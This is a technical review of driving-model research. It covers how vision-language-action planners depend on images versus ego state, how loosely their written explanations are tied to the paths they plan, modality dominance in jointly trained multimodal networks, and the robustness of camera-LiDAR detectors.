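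Later benchmarks depend less on how closely the planned path matches the human driver's. *VLG-Drive* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes three of them. NavTest, part of the NAVSIM benchmark, multiplies scores for avoiding collisions and staying on the road by an average of scores for progress, time to collision and comfort. NavHard adds 5,462 artificial starting positions, so the planner has to respond to a changed position on the road. HUGSIM is a closed-loop simulator in which other vehicles react and the car follows each plan for a quarter of a second before the planner makes a new one.

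### Removing the image from Impromptu-VLA

Open-loop and closed-loop tests can give different impressions of the same model. *Does Visual Information Play a Decisive Role in Vision-Language-Action Model Driving Behavior?* (He, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports both kinds of test on the 3-billion-weight version of Impromptu-VLA, a vision-language-action (VLA) model. VLA models take images and text and output actions. This one receives one front camera image and a text prompt containing ego state and the last three seconds of motion.

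He and colleagues altered the image without retraining the model. They measured path error on nuScenes and safety in NeuroNCAP, a closed-loop simulator in which the car meets dangerous situations such as a vehicle standing in its path. A higher safety score is better:

| Image | Path error | Safety score | Runs with a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.311 m | 1.555 | 76.6% |
| Replaced with random noise | 0.323 m | 1.471 | 73.7% |
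| Removed | 0.333 m | 1.328 | 79.3% |
| Most detail removed (90% downsampling) | 0.319 m | 1.066 | 85.0% |
| Large blocks of encoded image shuffled | 0.325 m | 1.680 | 73.1% |

Removing the image raised the path error by 7.1% and lowered the closed-loop safety score by 14.6%. The closed-loop test was therefore more sensitive to the missing image, but the model already collided in about three quarters of runs with its camera working, which left little room for the collision rate to rise.

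The model's performance also did not consistently drop as the image lost information. The model did worse with a picture stripped of most of its detail than with no picture, and shuffling blocks of the encoded image improved its score. He and colleagues suggest that shuffling may have made the model drive more cautiously. The degraded picture reduced the safety score by nearly a third, which shows that images affect this model's driving, but not that the model normally uses them to avoid obstacles.

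In one scenario with a stationary vehicle ahead, the model slowed down when it had the image and did not react without it. That is the expected use of vision, but it is one example from one model.

### Removing one pedestrian

Removing a whole image takes away the road, the traffic and the obstacles together. In *Beyond the Leaderboard*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) instead erased a single pedestrian from real camera frames and compared the paths that six released models planned with and without the pedestrian. Three of the six were VLA models. One of the others also used LiDAR, so for that model they deleted the pedestrian's LiDAR points as well.

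The main test used 246 NAVSIM scenes from Singapore with a pedestrian near the car's path. In most scenes the car was stationary and staying put was a correct plan, so Yang and colleagues also gave the models speed readings of 4 and 8 metres per second. They then selected the 787 cases in which the path planned without the pedestrian would have come within a metre of where the pedestrian was going to be.

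A response counted as avoidance if the pedestrian's presence moved the path by at least half a metre on average and increased the average clearance by at least half a metre. Only 15 of the 787 cases (1.9%) met this standard. At the recorded speeds alone, 1 of 53 cases met a slightly stricter standard.

The models did respond to their images, but often to something other than the pedestrian. Yang and colleagues darkened frames to resemble night, and a separate detector could still find the pedestrian in 89.9% of them. On a set of nuScenes frames, removing the pedestrian shifted the planned paths only 0.23 to 0.47 times as far as darkening the image did. Three of the six models planned to go faster in the dark, one of them by 37%, though a careful driver might slow down.

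The models also differed from each other. DiffusionDrive reacted in few scenes, but usually in the right direction, with a median gain in clearance of 2.16 metres. SimLingo moved towards the pedestrian in 32 scenes and away in 13. Its developers trained it in a simulator, so the unfamiliar look of real images may partly explain this.

These are open-loop results over 2.5 seconds, so they would not show a model braking later. The altered speeds may also have confused models that receive several frames, because a speed reading of 8 metres per second contradicts images from a stationary car. Even so, the median change in clearance was at most 3 centimetres for every model, which is very small when the path led so close to a person.

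### Availability and action authority in Alpamayo-1.5

A model might fail to avoid an obstacle because it has no internal record of it, because it cannot generate a suitable path, or because the record has too little influence on the path. Cercola, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Perceives but Doesn't Brake*, define a property to test for each cause:

- Availability is whether a fact about the scene can be read out of the model's internal visual representation.
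- Action-side sufficiency is whether the part of the model that generates paths can produce the safe response when it receives the necessary constraint directly.
- Action authority is how much the model's action changes when the fact changes and everything else stays the same.

For an obstacle, action authority is

D(paths planned with the obstacle, paths planned without it)

where D measures the difference between two sets of paths, and the car's motion history is the same in both. A "perception–action binding gap" is their term for a case where the fact is available and a safe response is possible, but authority is too weak to produce it.

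Cercola and colleagues looked for such a gap in Alpamayo-1.5, a VLA model from NVIDIA. It receives four camera views and the car's motion history, writes a short explanation of what it will do, and then generates a path for the next 6.4 seconds. The generator starts from random numbers and turns them into a path in small steps, so it can produce several different paths for one scene. They usually sampled six.

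One test of a driving model used pairs of matched scenes in the CARLA simulator. The scenes in each pair had the same location, camera views and motion history, but only one had a stationary obstacle in the lane. There were 144 obstacle scenes at six sites, with six kinds of object placed between 8 and 30 metres ahead. A linear decoder, which computes a weighted sum of the model's visual features, distinguished obstacle scenes from empty ones with an AUC of 0.998, where 1 would be perfect. Yet 58.1% of the model's sampled paths entered the area that the obstacle occupied, and 65.0% did so at six new sites.

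The obstacle affected the path only weakly. At 8 metres, most paths slowed almost to a stop, but too late to stay clear of it.

On 273 moments from real recordings, the distance the model planned to travel had a correlation of 0.645 with the car's speed and 0.009 with the distance to a stationary object ahead. These figures are weaker evidence than the matched scenes because most of the objects were vehicles parked at the kerb. The car did not need to brake for them, and only 2.5% of planned paths touched them, so a good driver's path would also depend on speed rather than on the distance to them.

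Cercola and colleagues also removed one input at a time on 120 other recordings. Removing the motion history changed the movement along the road roughly ten times as much as blanking the cameras did, and about 12 times as much on recordings of unusual events such as roadworks and dense pedestrian traffic. Some of this difference is unavoidable, because without the motion history the model has no direct reading of the car's speed.

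Closed-loop simulations reconstructed from real drives tested whether a model that responds too weakly at first corrects itself as it gets closer. Adding a stationary vehicle 40 metres ahead in 24 scenes raised the rate of front collisions from about one run in four to about four in five, although gentle braking of 0.35 to 1.4 metres per second squared would have been enough to stop.

In a stricter version, the researchers made a vehicle already driving ahead stop at a point on its recorded path, without inserting anything into the scene. In the 24 scenes where the car had to brake to avoid the vehicle, Alpamayo-1.5 slowed by about 2 metres per second but still hit it in 13. It had no such collisions when the vehicle drove on. This is the best evidence that the failure matters for driving, because the vehicle was already part of the scene and the model could replan throughout the approach.

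### Making the same generator brake

To test action-side sufficiency, Cercola and colleagues steered the path generator without changing any of its weights. They added a correction to each step:

new path = current path + the network's usual step − η × gradient of the penalty

Here η sets the strength of the correction. The penalty increases when the path goes beyond a safe stopping distance, so the correction shortens it. The safe distance is

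distance to the obstacle's centre − half the obstacle's length − length of the car's front − safety buffer

with a minimum of 1 metre. Suppose a 4-metre car is centred 20 metres away, the front of the ego vehicle extends 4 metres beyond its reference point, and the buffer is 2 metres. The limit is then 20 − 2 − 4 − 2 = 12 metres.

When the experimenters supplied the obstacle's exact position and size, the share of paths that entered its area fell from 58.1% to 14.5% at the original sites and from 65.0% to 6.0% at the new ones. In all the remaining cases at the original sites, the obstacle was 8 metres away, where a car or truck left too little room to stop. In the closed-loop test with the stopping vehicle, collisions fell from 13 of 24 to none.

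The unchanged generator can therefore produce braking paths. The experiment is weaker evidence that the generator would brake if it received more of the visual information, because the penalty itself pushes the path towards a stop. The driving was also very cautious, with a median clearance of 18 metres in the closed-loop test. The correction was always on, so the test did not require the system to decide when to brake.

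Cercola and colleagues then replaced the exact position with an estimate from the model's own visual features. At the new CARLA sites, the share of paths entering the obstacle's area fell from 65.0% to 28.6% with a decoder that averaged features over the image, and to 11.7% with one that kept track of where the features were. Neither decoder measurably shortened the planned paths on matched empty roads. The model's features therefore contained enough information about these obstacles to prevent most of the failures.

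The decoders did not work on images from the closed-loop simulator, which look different. After retraining on those images, they were better at telling vehicles from empty road than at telling a stopped vehicle ahead from a moving one. The AUC of 0.998 thus shows that the presence of an obstacle could be decoded in the CARLA scenes, but not that the model represents the more useful fact that a vehicle ahead has stopped. Cercola and colleagues also acknowledge that a decoder's success does not prove that the model uses the information.

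The study used only synthetic hazards and examined only Alpamayo-1.5 in depth. A shorter test of Senna, which outputs driving decisions in words, found a similar weakness. Senna's decision was to slow down or stop in 12% of cases with or without a hazard, even though it often described the stopped vehicle. Changing its speed reading, however, changed how often it braked. The models differ in too many ways for this comparison to establish a common cause.

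### Written reasoning and the planned path

Some VLA models write an explanation before they plan, and a reader may take it as the reason for the action. *Perceives but Doesn't Brake* tests whether it is. Turning a stopped vehicle sideways across the lane, 8 metres ahead, raised the share of Alpamayo-1.5's explanations that called for a stop from 10.4% to 99.0%, but changed the planned distance by only 0.41 metres. Most paths at that range already slowed almost to a stop, which limited how much the distance could change.

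*CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models that explain a scene well also plan well. The benchmark has 7,285 questions about what influences the car in nuScenes scenes, such as whether it would still have moved off if the light had been red. It also has 1,000 reference paths for altered versions of the scenes. The paper evaluates ten driving models and three general vision-language models. The best model answered 70.6% of the questions correctly and Alpamayo-1.5 answered 36.9% correctly, compared with 45.8% for random guessing.

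Across the 13 models, the correlation between correct answers and path error was about −0.1. With so few models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.5. Comparing models also cannot show whether the reasoning inside any one of them affects its path.

Chembu and colleagues replaced the models' written explanations in one scene, in which the car was accelerating through a green light. The five replacements called for caution, emergency braking, faster driving, a left turn and a right turn. None of them noticeably changed Alpamayo-1.5's path, even when the researchers also hid the images and the motion history. OpenREAD, another driving model, responded to the text only when they hid the images. Removing the explanation alone made little or no difference to either model's path, but removing the images as well caused large errors, so the images did influence the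 path in this scene.

A larger study found a small effect of the text. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, edited the explanations of four VLA models on two datasets. Any change of wording can move a path slightly, so they subtracted the effect of a paraphrase with the same meaning. They also blanked the cameras for comparison. The table gives the average movement of the path:

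| Model and dataset | Decision in the text rewritten | Text deleted | Cameras blanked |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 0.20 m | 0.45 m | 2.37 m |
| ORION, DriveLM | −0.02 m | 0.18 m | 2.41 m |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.26 m | 0.67 m | 2.58 m |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.48 m | 0.22 m | 3.24 m |
| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.64 m | 0.01 m | 3.28 m |

A negative number means that the edit moved the path less than the paraphrase did. For AutoVLA and ORION, the presence of text mattered more than its meaning. Alpamayo-1.5 responded to the meaning, but at most about a fifth as much as it responded to blank cameras. This result disagrees with *CausalDriveBench*, which found no effect. The larger study is better evidence because it used 349 driving events for the Alpamayo models instead of one.

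Manalu and colleagues also compared the direction given in a model's text with the side on which its path ended. AutoVLA's path matched its text in 187 of 202 cases on DriveLM, while Alpamayo-1.5's matched in 71 of 155. Some of Alpamayo-1.5's mismatches may not be contradictions, because its text includes small manoeuvres such as nudging left around a parked truck, and on a road that bends right, a path that does this can still end on the right.

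When researchers erased an object that a model had named as a reason for its action, the new explanation no longer mentioned the object, but the model's path did not always follow that explanation. An accurate description of the scene therefore does not show that the model will act on it.

### Where vision has more control

The camera-blanking results show that images do affect the paths of VLA models, by 2.4 to 3.3 metres on average in the tests by Manalu and colleagues. In Alpamayo-1.5, motion history dominated mainly for speed and distance along the road, while vision had much more relative influence on sideways movement. This makes sense because the shape of the road ahead is often visible only in the images.

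Developers can also design a planner to depend more on vision. Zhang and colleagues' VLG-Drive combines features from a vision-language model with features from a model that estimates 3D geometry from images. Its planner receives these features and a route command but no direct ego-state input, although the vision-language model does receive a text description of recent motion. When the researchers retrained the system without that text, its scores changed little, from 88.27 to 87.85 on NavTest and from 31.78 to 31.84 on NavHard.

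Another change shows that the planner uses detailed visual information. Shifting the vision-language features sideways by one cell, out of line with the geometry, lowered the scores by 2.53 and 4.14 points. On HUGSIM, VLG-Drive scored 25.9, compared with 21.2 for LTF, an older planner that receives ego state along with its camera images. The 95% interval for the difference was 1.1 to 8.4 points. VLG-Drive can therefore perform well by current standards without direct ego state, although the two planners differ in many other ways.

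Despite these results, the planner may still be copying from past motion, because it can infer that motion from the geometry model's images, which come from three moments. With images from a single moment, the NavTest score fell to 83.30 and the NavHard score to 28.68. Earlier images also help in estimating distance, so the drop does not show how much the planner relied on past motion. Zhang and colleagues did not test whether removing a hazard changes the planned path.

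VaVAM plans from video without an ego-state input, and its results show that a stronger response to images is not always safer. Cercola and colleagues compared it with Alpamayo-1.5. In open-loop tests, VaVAM's paths entered obstacles' areas much less often, partly because it moved sideways more. In closed-loop driving, the two models collided at the same rate in the same scenes, and VaVAM left the drivable area in most runs.

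## How joint training lets one sensor dominate

Several of the planners described above receive both camera images and ego state but depend mainly on ego state. A network that combines cameras, LiDAR and radar can develop the same kind of imbalance, called modality dominance, in which it relies on one modality and underuses the others. One sensor's shortcut can then become the whole network's shortcut, because an output that depends only on the camera also depends on the spurious cues in the camera's images.

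### One error for all branches

In joint fusion, every branch learns from the error of the same output. Peng, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Balanced Multimodal Learning via On-the-fly Gradient Modulation*, worked out the consequence for a late-fusion network, whose output is a sum with one term for each modality. With a camera and a LiDAR, the correction to the LiDAR encoder is

error of the fused output × effect of the LiDAR encoder's weights on the LiDAR term

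The camera branch affects only the first factor. Once the camera branch has made the error small, the LiDAR encoder gets little correction, even if its features are poor.

This is gradient starvation between sensors, but the LiDAR branch can still learn from frames where the dominant camera cue is wrong. Suppose the cue is right on 950 of 1,000 training frames and equally confident but wrong on the other 50. With cross-entropy loss and margins of 5 and −5, those 50 frames account for nearly nine-tenths of the remaining error. However, a large network may memorise them instead.

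Peng and colleagues trained a network jointly on the pictures and sound of VGG-Sound, then froze each encoder and trained a new classifier on its features. Each encoder did worse than one trained alone, although the fused network was more accurate than either single-modality network. Du and colleagues made the same comparison on VGG-Sound and on UCF101, a set of human action videos. For UCF101, the second modality was optical flow, which records how each part of the picture moves.

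| Encoder | Accuracy after joint training | Accuracy after separate training |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-Sound, pictures | 15.6% | 23.2% |
| VGG-Sound, sound | 43.4% | 45.2% |
| UCF101, pictures | 75.7% | 77.1% |
| UCF101, optical flow | 48.1% | 75.0% |

On UCF101, the optical-flow encoder lost 27 points under joint training, while the picture encoder lost 1.4. When Du and colleagues merged the features with an attention layer, which weights them differently for each example, the optical-flow encoder reached only 7.7%.

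A network can fail to use a modality even when the corrections are strong. In *SynIB*, Kontras, Gagaleska and colleagues (2026) trained a network on artificial data in which one modality was enough for 90% of the examples and the other 10% required both. The examples that required both produced the strongest corrections, much like the 50 exceptions above, but the network memorised them. Its training error on them fell to zero, while its accuracy on new ones was 50.1%, no better than guessing. Overall accuracy was still 94.4%.

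### The conditional utilization rate

Wu, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing and Overcoming the Greedy Nature of Learning*, proposed a measure of how much a trained network gains from each modality. In their networks, each modality has its own branch with its own output. The branches exchange information at several layers, and the final answer is the average of the two outputs. To cut off the exchange, the researchers replace the information from the other branch with its average over the training data. The conditional utilization rate of modality 1 given modality 0 is

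u(1 | 0) = (A₀ − A₀′) / A₀

where A₀ is the accuracy of branch 0 when it receives information from modality 1, and A₀′ is its accuracy when it does not.

One of their networks recognised hand gestures from a colour camera (RGB) and a depth camera. The rate was 0.63 for depth given RGB and 0.01 for RGB given depth. If each branch were right 80% of the time with the exchange working, the colour branch would fall to 29.6% without depth, and the depth branch would fall to 79.2% without colour. The network as a whole therefore depended almost entirely on depth.

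A low rate does not prove that training neglected a modality, because a colour camera that duplicated the depth camera's information would also add little. The collapse of the colour branch is better evidence because it shows how poorly that branch performed alone. Showing that joint training was the cause would also require knowing the accuracy of a network trained only on colour.

Wu and colleagues explain the imbalance with their greedy learner hypothesis, which holds that a jointly trained network comes to rely on the modality it can learn from fastest and does not go on to learn the others. They trained each kind of network many times with different learning rates and starting weights. For gestures, the signed difference between the two utilization rates averaged about 0.4. When both inputs were copies of the same modality, it averaged about zero, because the imbalance favoured each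 copy equally often. Stronger L1 regularisation, which pushes weights towards zero, increased the imbalance in a task with two views of 3D objects.

Each branch here has its own error, so the cause cannot be exactly the one Peng and colleagues describe. A branch can reduce its error by learning from its own sensor or by using information from the other branch. If using the other branch's information is quicker, the branch's own encoder stays poorly trained.

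### The coloured and grey digits

The clearest case in their paper combines a reliable modality with one that contains a shortcut. Each of 60,000 training examples paired a grey image of a handwritten digit with a coloured one. The colour was strongly correlated with the digit in the training data but only weakly in the evaluation data. The grey images were equally informative in both.

| Network | Accuracy once colour was unreliable |
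|---|---|
| Grey images only | 99.1% |
| Coloured images only | 41% |
| Both, ordinary joint training | 45.3% |
| Both, balanced training | 91.0% |

Adding the coloured image lowered the network's accuracy by almost 54 points, even though the network still received the grey image, which had been enough for 99.1% on its own. The fused network did only slightly better than the one given only coloured images, so it had inherited the colour shortcut.

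The last row comes from an algorithm that gives the neglected modality extra training steps. In that network, the grey branch alone scored 99.2%, so it had learned the digits as well as a separate network does. The remaining loss of about eight points came from averaging its output with the coloured branch's output. Training the branches separately would leave the same problem, because a confident wrong output from a model that relies on a shortcut can outweigh a correct output from the other model.

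Dominance did much less visible harm on the natural datasets. Ordinary joint training was 2.2 points more accurate than the best single-modality network on gestures and 0.8 points more accurate on 3D objects. The favoured modality was as reliable in those tests as in training, so the networks lost little accuracy by depending on it.

Kontras and colleagues built a harder version in which the network needs both modalities. Each modality contains one bit, and the label depends on whether the two bits differ. One modality also contains a cue that correlates with the label only in the training data. When they raised the cue's strength to 0.6 or more, ordinary fusion fell to chance on the test data. The network had learned the cue in one modality instead of the relation between the two bits.

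### How long one modality leads

In *Understanding Unimodal Bias in Multimodal Deep Linear Networks* (2023), Zhang, Latham and Saxe calculated how long a network keeps using only one modality, a period they call the unimodal phase. Their networks are linear, meaning each layer only multiplies and adds. Training starts from small random weights and minimises squared error.

With early fusion, these networks learned both modalities at almost the same time. With later fusion, they learned one modality, and the error plateaued for a while before they learned the other. The delay arises because each layer's update is proportional to the weights in the other layers of its branch, so small weights grow slowly at first and then very quickly. The branch for the modality with the stronger link to the target gets through the slow phase first, which removes some of the error that was driving learning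 in the other branch.

For two inputs that are single numbers, the result for late fusion can be written simply. Let s_A and s_B be the covariances of inputs A and B with the target, c the covariance between the inputs, and v_A the variance of A. If the network learns A at time t_A and B at time t_B, then

t_B / t_A = 1 + (s_A − s_B) / |s_B − s_A × c / v_A|

The table gives the ratio when both inputs and the target have a variance of 1, s_A is 0.8 and s_B is 0.6:

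| Correlation between the inputs | t_B / t_A |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.33 |
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 6 |
| 0.75 | The network never learns B |

At a correlation of 0.75, B adds no information about the target beyond what A provides. An engineer may add a LiDAR as a backup precisely because it confirms what the camera detects, but if the two always agree in the training data, training does not push the network to learn to use the LiDAR.

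During the unimodal phase, the network also attributes some of B's contribution to A. With a correlation of 0.5, the weight on A rises to 0.8, then falls to 0.67 once the network has learned B. If training stops before the weight has finished falling, the network relies on A more than the data justify.

The modality a network learns first is not always the more useful one. Suppose the inputs A and B are uncorrelated, with variances of 4 and 1, and the target is A + 3B. Their covariances with the target are 4 and 3, so the network learns A first. But B accounts for 9 units of the target's variance and A for only 4. Zhang, Latham and Saxe call this a "superficial modality preference". In *The Illusion of Balanced Multimodal Sentiment Analysis*, Kaffeza, Georgiou and Potamianos (2026) also distinguish how quickly a modality fits the training data from how much it contributes to correct predictions.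 They argue that several balancing algorithms confuse the two.

### Why late fusion is no cure

Merging the branches at a later layer lengthens the unimodal phase. Learning the first modality strengthens the shared layers, which the second modality also needs. Branches that merge early share most of their layers, but with a late merge, most of the second branch's layers have to be learned separately.

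Zhang, Latham and Saxe checked this with nonlinear networks that received two images of the same digit, either of which could be noisy. They measured the ratio of the time the network took to learn from the second modality to the time it took to learn from the first. In fully connected networks, the ratio rose from 1.30 at the earliest merge point to 6.38 at the latest. In convolutional networks, it rose from 1.04 to 2.53, and nearly all of the increase occurred at the two latest merge points.

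Their paper also calls its late-fusion networks "decision-level", although the branches train together, so the label does not guarantee that the sensors are independent.

Early fusion can also leave a network relying on one modality. In one task, the target was the sum of a simple linear signal from one modality and a more complex signal from the other, which depended on whether two values differed. Two-layer late-fusion networks always learned the task, but early-fusion networks sometimes got stuck using only the linear signal when it varied widely. Zhang, Latham and Saxe suggest that the choice of fusion depth is a trade-off, because early fusion helps a network learn relations between modalities and late fusion helps it learn features that need different processing in each.

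### When the imbalance becomes permanent

In the linear theory, the unimodal phase ends and does no lasting harm if there is plenty of data. With too few examples for the number of weights, the network starts to overfit the first modality during this phase, so its error on new data rises before it has learned the second. Stopping training at the lowest validation error, which is common practice, then produces a network that uses only one modality. Training for longer brings in the second modality, but by then the network has overfitted the first and may do worse than a single-modality network.

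The imbalance may become permanent even earlier in deep networks. Kleinman, Achille and Soatto, in *Critical Learning Periods for Multisensory Integration in Deep Networks* (2022), studied inputs that were equally informative and equally easy to learn, such as the two images of a stereo pair. Whether the network combined them still depended on the first part of training. They conclude that analyses of where training ends are irrelevant to deep networks, and that results from wide, shallow networks do not apply to them. This limits how well the linear theory can predict the behaviour of a driving network.

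*Understanding and Overcoming Cross-modal Fusion Bias in Multimodal Anomaly Detection* (2026) found a similar effect in three models that detect anomalies using colour and depth cameras. In every model, joint training suppressed one modality that performed well when trained alone, and interference early in training did irreversible damage.

The evidence is mixed on whether it helps to train the encoders separately before joining them. Kleinman, Achille and Soatto advise against it, because their analysis suggests that such a network fails to learn information that exists only in the combination of inputs. *Shaping Initial State Prevents Modality Competition in Multi-modal Fusion* (2025) reports an experiment that started joint training from 25 combinations of partly trained sound and picture encoders. The potential for learning from both inputs together was greatest after a moderate amount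 of separate training. Pairing a fully pretrained camera encoder with an untrained LiDAR encoder gives the camera a large head start, which these results suggest may hinder learning from the two sensors together.

### Modality competition and modality laziness

In the linear theory, the data determine which modality leads. Huang, Lin and colleagues (2022) show in *Modality Competition* that this can also depend on chance. They analyse a late-fusion classifier with one nonlinear layer per modality. For each class, the modality that leads is the one whose features happen to match the random starting weights better, after allowing for signal strength.

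A small lead is enough for one sensor to dominate because a feature grows faster as it gets stronger. Suppose a feature grows at a rate equal to the square of its strength, and two features start at 0.011 and 0.010. When the first reaches 1, the second is still at about 0.1, so a 10% lead has become tenfold. The loss then falls, and the second feature stays weak. Even a much weaker modality has some chance of getting ahead, so two networks trained on the same data could end up depending on different sensors for the same class.

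According to the theorem, the fused network reaches zero training error, but with some probability a given encoder has a test error of at least 1/K, where K is the number of classes. The paper overstates this result by describing it as close to random guessing. With 100 classes, the lower bound is only 1%, the same as missing one class entirely. The comparison with separate training is more informative. If one modality alone would give an error of 1% and the other 4%, and the better one gets ahead during training 70% of the time, the fused network's error is about 0.7 × 1% + 0.3 × 4% = 1.9%, which is worse than using the better modality alone.

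Huang and colleagues also trained a network to classify products from pictures and text. After joint training, the picture encoder had zero accuracy on some classes that a picture-only network could partly recognise, including "fabric" and "business".

Du and colleagues use the term "modality laziness" for the poor encoders that result from joint training. They assume that a network learns the most predictive features first, whichever modality they come from, and stops learning once it classifies every training example correctly. If a camera network needs five features to reach that point and a LiDAR network needs four, training them separately yields nine features. Joint training yields at most four in total, because four are enough to classify every training example.

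In modality competition, an encoder can miss a feature because of its starting weights, whereas in modality laziness it misses the feature because the network can already fit the training data without it. Training for longer would not help in either case, but harder or more varied training examples should help against laziness, since they leave the network more errors to learn from.

Chaudhuri, Dutta and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at Multimodal Representation Collapse*, propose a cause other than learning speed. After fusion, a single unit in the network may respond both to a useful feature of one modality and to noise from another. The network then cannot adjust one without affecting the other, and the noise cancels the useful features of the modality it came from. They prove a lower limit on the share of units that mix modalities, which is 1/2 for two modalities and 2/3 for three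 when all encoders produce the same number of features. By this account, adding a third sensor could make it harder for the network to use the first two.

### Joint and separate training compared

If joint training damages the encoders, separately trained networks with the same number of weights should do better. Burenko and Vetrov tested this in July 2026. One test used CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. Each example paired two different photographs from the same class, which served as the two modalities. The first came from 5% of the training images and the second from the other 95%. They also tested an even split, and CREMA-D, a set of clips of actors speaking with different emotions.

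| Data | Joint, late fusion | Joint, intermediate fusion | Two separate networks, stronger modality only | Two separate networks, one per modality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, 5% and 95% | 34.0% | 35.3% | 78.5% | 74.1% |
| CIFAR-100, 50% and 50% | 82.5% | 82.4% | 71.6% | 86.9% |
| CREMA-D, sound and video | 56.7% | 58.7% | 62.8% | 71.1% |

The first row shows how badly joint training can fail without any planted cue. Each photograph in the small pool appears about 19 times as often as each one in the large pool. The network can fit those few photographs quickly, which leaves little error for learning from the large pool. The weaker modality dominates because it is easier to fit. Merging the branches one step earlier made almost no difference.

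Joint training did better on some tasks. On a two-class version of CMU-MOSEI, a dataset on the sentiment of spoken opinions, joint training with three encoders scored 80.0%, compared with 77.2% for three separate networks. Joint training also did better on Hateful Memes, where a harmless picture and a harmless caption can be hateful together. But the jointly trained network scored 72.4% and a text-only network scored 71.3%, so Burenko and Vetrov leave open whether the joint network had learned to combine picture and caption.

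Kaffeza and colleagues also found an advantage for joint training on CMU-MOSI, a smaller sentiment dataset with text, sound and video. Averaging separately trained models gave 72.6%, joint training gave 74.9%, and training each encoder alone before joint training gave 75.7%. The encoders in both sentiment datasets received features already extracted by other software, so joint training could do them less harm. Separate training seems to help most when the encoders have to learn from raw data and one modality is much easier to fit. None of these comparisons involves detecting objects or driving, so the size of the differences is a poor guide to how much separate training would help in a car.

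### When a second sensor breaks a shortcut

A pedestrian printed on the side of a bus is a spurious cue in a camera image. The picture has a person's outline and colours, but the LiDAR points lie on the flat side of the bus. A real pedestrian would appear as a separate group of points in front of the bus. The LiDAR data therefore contains the information the network needs to reject the false pedestrian.

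Whether the network rejects a flat image of a pedestrian depends on how much the LiDAR branch contributes. Suppose the network adds the two branches' scores, a positive total means "pedestrian", and the camera branch gives +4. If the LiDAR branch has learned to give −5 for a flat surface, the total is −1 and the network reports no pedestrian. If joint training has left the LiDAR branch so weak that it gives only −0.5, the total is 3.5, which corresponds to a 97% probability of a pedestrian.

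Extending the earlier two-cue linear model, which has a core cue of size 1 and a spurious cue of size 5, shows what the second sensor has to supply. All cues agree in training. The last column gives the output when every copy of the spurious cue changes sign, and the correct output is 1.

| What the second sensor adds | Spurious share of the output in training | Output after the change |
|---|---|---|
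| Nothing | 96% | −0.92 |
| A core cue of size 1 | 93% | −0.85 |
| A core cue of size 5 | 49% | 0.02 |
| A core cue of size 10 | 20% | 0.60 |
| The same spurious cue, size 5 | 98% | −0.96 |

A second sensor with a reliable cue barely helps if that cue is much harder to learn than the shortcut. The sensor corrects the answer only when its cue is about as easy to learn as the shortcut, and does so confidently only when its cue is easier. This model is far simpler than a detector, but its results agree with those from the coloured digits, where a good grey image did not protect the network from the shortcut.

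Adding a sensor makes the shortcut slightly worse when both sensors pick up the same spurious cue, as in the last row. Suppose most pedestrians in the training data stand beside bus shelters. Shelters are visible to the camera and have a distinctive shape in the LiDAR points, so a network could learn from both sensors to expect a person near one. The two branches would then agree on a false pedestrian at an empty shelter, and their agreement would not be evidence of a correct detection because both rely on the same cue. Both could also give a low score to a real pedestrian on an open road.

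The training data must also include cases where the sensors disagree. If everything that looks like a person in the camera images is a real person, the LiDAR only confirms what the camera shows, and the network can fit the labels without it. A few buses with pedestrians printed on them would produce errors that the network could correct by using the LiDAR, although a large network might memorise those particular buses instead. More varied examples would make memorising harder, so that using depth would be the simpler way to fit the labels.

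Even then, a network can ignore a sensor that would have exposed the error, as TF++ did with its LiDAR in the *Fail2Drive* tests.

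## What fused detectors do when a sensor degrades

Engineers can measure modality dominance in a detector by degrading one sensor's data and recording how far the score falls. Many camera-LiDAR detectors lose far more accuracy when the LiDAR fails than when the cameras do, while the camera-radar detectors tested so far depend mainly on the camera. The lost sensor may have supplied information that the other could not, so a large drop does not always mean that the network neglected the other sensor.

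### How a bird's-eye-view detector works

Two groups published detectors named BEVFusion in 2022, each in a paper of the same name. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2022) built one and Liang, Xie and colleagues (2022) built the other. Both detectors put the features from every sensor on one bird's-eye-view (BEV) grid, a flat map of the ground around the car:

1. An image network turns each camera picture into features and estimates how far away each part of the picture is. It then uses the camera's known position and angle to place the features on the grid. If it gives part of a picture a 70% chance of being 20 metres away and a 30% chance of being 21, it divides the features between those two places in that proportion.
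2. A LiDAR network groups the laser points into small blocks, computes features for each block and flattens them onto the same grid. It does not have to estimate distance, because the laser measured it.
3. A fusion layer joins the camera and LiDAR features in each cell and mixes them with those of neighbouring cells.
4. A detection head uses the merged grid to output a box for each object, with its class, position and size.

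If we ignore neighbouring cells, the fusion layer adds a camera term and a LiDAR term in each cell, much like the late-fusion sum described earlier. When the LiDAR fails, the camera term may stay the same, but the sum is unlike anything the detection head received in training.

The usual score is mean average precision (mAP), which runs from 0 to 100 and measures how well a detector finds objects in the right places without false alarms. On nuScenes, Liang and colleagues measured 22.7 for their camera branch alone, 64.9 for a strong LiDAR branch alone and 67.9 for the two together. With a weaker LiDAR branch, the corresponding scores were 22.9, 35.1 and 53.5. The cameras added 18.4 points to the weak LiDAR branch but only 3 to the strong one.

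### The corruption benchmarks

In *Benchmarking the Robustness of LiDAR-Camera Fusion for 3D Object Detection*, Yu, Tang and colleagues (2022) simulated seven kinds of sensor fault, including dirty lenses, frozen frames and a LiDAR with a restricted view. They tested three fused detectors and two that use a single sensor. The table gives mAP on nuScenes:

| Detector | Sensors | All data | Only the front camera working | LiDAR covers 120° | No LiDAR points |
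|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETR3D | Cameras | 34.9 | 3.3 | – | – |
| CenterPoint | LiDAR | 56.8 | – | 15.6 | 0 |
| PointAugmenting | Both | 46.9 | 31.6 | 13.3 | 0 |
| MVX-Net | Both | 61.0 | 17.5 | 17.6 | 0 |
| TransFusion | Both | 66.9 | 64.4 | 20.3 | 0 |

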